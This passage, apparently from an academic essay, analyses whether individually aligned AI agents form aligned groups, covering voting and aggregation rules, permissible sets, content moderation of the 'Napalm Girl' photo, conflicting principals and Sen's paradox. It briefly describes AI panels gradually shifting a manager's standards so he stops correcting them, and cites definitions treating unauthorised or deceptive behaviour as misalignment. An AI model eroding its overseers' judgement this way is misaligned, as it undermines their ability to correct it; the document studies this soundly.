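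The budget example supports the first part of this argument with a case the experiments lack, in which every member is aligned by construction. But the theorems also show when alignment does carry over. Suppose nine agents form three panels of three, and the panels' answers then go to a second vote. If the company's only rule is "never fund both 1 and 2", the outcome of a majority vote satisfies it at both levels, and would at any further level, because majority voting can't break a rule of that form when every voter follows it.

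For the deletion rule, if both levels use the premise-based rule, the final answers are always permissible, but endorsement can fail. Under the veto rule, which accepts a condition only if all the voters accept it, permissibility and endorsement both hold at every level. However, the veto rule often blocks good deletions. If all three conditions hold and each agent judges each condition correctly 90% of the time, one panel of three approves the deletion 38.7% of the time, and nine agents in three panels approve it only 5.8% of the time.

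Individually aligned agents can form an aligned group if the principal can write down its rules and is willing to use a suitable procedure. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions, but objects to general guarantees. It can also help to assess the group as a whole, because a simple group-level check can catch overspending that tests of individual agents miss.

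This reply does not apply to the higher levels that worry Großmann. No one has a permissible set for a whole society, and a company cannot choose the rule by which customers, competitors and regulators respond to its agents. Großmann adds that AI systems may change the values by which people judge them, which he calls performative target shift. A manager who reads a panel's conclusions every day might gradually adopt its standards and stop correcting it. The company would still formally control the panel, and the panel's decisions would increasingly match what the manager wants.

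### Who decides what is permissible?

Judging whether a decision is permissible requires a set of permissible options. A company may take this set from its own policies, but developers of systems that affect many people often try to derive it from what those people want. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call this social aggregation and distinguish it from moral aggregation, which weighs the morally relevant features of a choice. One common form of social aggregation is to train a model on people's feedback about its answers. Because people disagree about ethics, social aggregation may look like a way to avoid settling moral questions.

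Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining views still requires someone to decide whose views count, how to record and weigh them, and which procedure to use. Each of these choices affects the result.

Their main example shows how much the decision depends on the procedure. A moderation program must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. The table shows how three features of the photograph count for or against each option.

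| | Shows a naked child | In the public domain | Historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | for | neutral | against |
| Keep the post | against | for | for |

The same entries about the photograph can give different results depending on the rule for combining them. If an option is permissible when at least two features count in its favour, the only permissible option is to keep the post. If a single feature against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. When no option is permissible, Baum and Slavkovik suggest choosing the least objectionable one, asking a person or postponing the decision.

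The same is true of the rule that combines a panel's votes, because choosing between the premise-based and conclusion-based rules means deciding how much worse a wrong deletion is than a missed one. A developer who keeps a software library's default setting makes that choice without noticing.

Defenders of fair procedures can accept much of this. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose aligning AI with principles that a fair process produces instead of with one fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one set is correct, but replies that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. The proposal can still help, because people who disagree about the photograph may agree about who should decide and how others can appeal. If they disagree about that too, it achieves little.

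Baum and Slavkovik allow for social aggregation, but they want designers to state their assumptions and build systems whose decisions people can trace, challenge and change. Of the four definitions, control fits these aims best because it is the only one that includes correction. But it also gives the principal most of the responsibility, and a principal that never examines the procedure gains little from being able to correct it.

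### Can a contradictory group be aligned?

One may object that a contradiction is a fault in logic and has little to do with alignment, since a contradictory group may do no harm and a consistent one may pursue a bad goal. Both can happen. If the release panel finds that a change is tested and authorised but votes against releasing it, and the company reads only the last answer, the contradiction has no effect. A panel that helps a fraudulent lender mislead its customers can satisfy all four definitions, because they compare the group with its principal and its members, and here the principal is the source of the problem.

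The objection does not rule out incoherence as a form of misalignment, because harm is a poor test of alignment. Großmann notes that recent definitions by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time rather than by how it turned out. If a panel overspends and a supplier then happens to cancel one project, the panel still broke a rule that existed before the vote.

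Whether a contradiction breaks the principal's rules depends on what those rules cover. A contradictory record may not break a rule about actions. The release panel's answers cannot all be true, but if the false one is "authorised", holding the change back was correct. A contradictory record does break a rule about the record itself, such as a duty to give a regulator consistent reasons for each decision. The budget contradiction breaks a rule about actions, because each "yes" leads to a payment.

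Contradictions do the most damage when several parts of a system act on different answers. A deployment program may read "tested" and "authorised" and ship the change, while a messaging program reads "do not release" and tells customers to expect a delay. In the budget example, three purchasing agents might each read the result for one project and place an order. Each order would match the group's decision on that project, but none of the agents would see the total.

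Contradictory decisions also let people choose the result. Anyone who sets the order of the questions can influence a group's decision, and if the votes contradict each other, people can influence the outcome even after the vote by choosing which votes to cite. A product manager who wants the release can accurately cite the panel's votes on the conditions, while a colleague who opposes it can accurately cite the vote on release. Großmann mentions a related finding by Bajaj and colleagues (2026) that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially alter their collective decision, even with identical models and prompts.

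A program that reasons from the record can spread the error. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so an automated reasoner that accepted both the release panel's answers and the company's rule could "prove" that a customer is owed a refund. Most business software doesn't reason this way. A language model given the same record would probably pick one of the answers, and another copy of the model might pick a different one.

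The company can ignore the contradiction if only one program uses a single answer once and nobody needs the reasons. It can also keep the contradictory votes as a sign that the case was difficult, as long as one rule determines which answer everyone acts on.

### When principals conflict

If agents serve m principals with permissible sets P₁ to Pₘ, permissibility for all of them requires

F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ∈ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₘ

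where the right-hand side contains the judgment sets that every principal permits. If there are none, no aggregation rule can satisfy this condition, whatever the agents think. Each agent can still be aligned with its own principal, so member alignment is easy to achieve here and reveals nothing about the conflict.

Checking the principals two at a time may not reveal a conflict either. Suppose firm A requires the group to fund projects 1 and 2 together or not at all, because they share equipment. Firm B requires the same of projects 2 and 3. Firm C requires the group to fund exactly one of projects 1 and 3, because they compete for the same customers. Any two firms can agree: A and B can fund everything, A and C can fund projects 1 and 2, and B and C can fund projects 2 and 3. But A's and B's rules together require the group to fund both projects 1 and 3 or neither, which C forbids. Majority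 votes can contradict each other through the same pattern of consistency in pairs but not overall.

Hung and colleagues' triage agents may face a conflict of this kind. If the utilitarian theory requires doctors to move a ventilator from one patient to save two others, and the duty-based theory forbids taking it away, no decision satisfies both. Further discussion can produce agreement only if an agent departs from its assigned theory.

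Endorsement is still possible, since the group can adopt any one member's judgments, but the other members' principals may not accept them. Control becomes harder to define. If firms A and B can each override any group decision, A may fund a project, B may cancel it, and A may restore it. The firms need to agree in advance who has the final say on each question.

Baum and Slavkovik support giving some people such authority. They argue that treating everyone's input identically is not always right, since a doctor's role may justify a veto over a medical system and a personal device may properly follow its owner's values. They connect this to a condition introduced by the economist Amartya Sen in 1970, which gives certain individuals decisive power over particular issues. Sen proved that no rule can always satisfy this condition together with other reasonable ones, including respect for unanimous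 preferences.

Two firms deciding whether to publish reports on a shared security failure can run into Sen's problem. Each firm has the final word on its own report. Each would most like only the other to publish, followed by both publishing, neither publishing, and only itself publishing. Whatever the other firm does, each is better off keeping its own report private, so neither publishes, even though both would prefer that both had. Each firm's agent has followed its instructions, and each firm has kept control over its own report.

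The firms can avoid this problem by signing a contract that requires both to publish. The contract acts as a joint principal with its own permissible set, which may differ from what either firm would have chosen alone. An auditor can test the group against the contract, but the moral choices lie in setting its terms and deciding who gets to negotiate them. Customers whose data the security failure may have exposed, for example, did not sign it.
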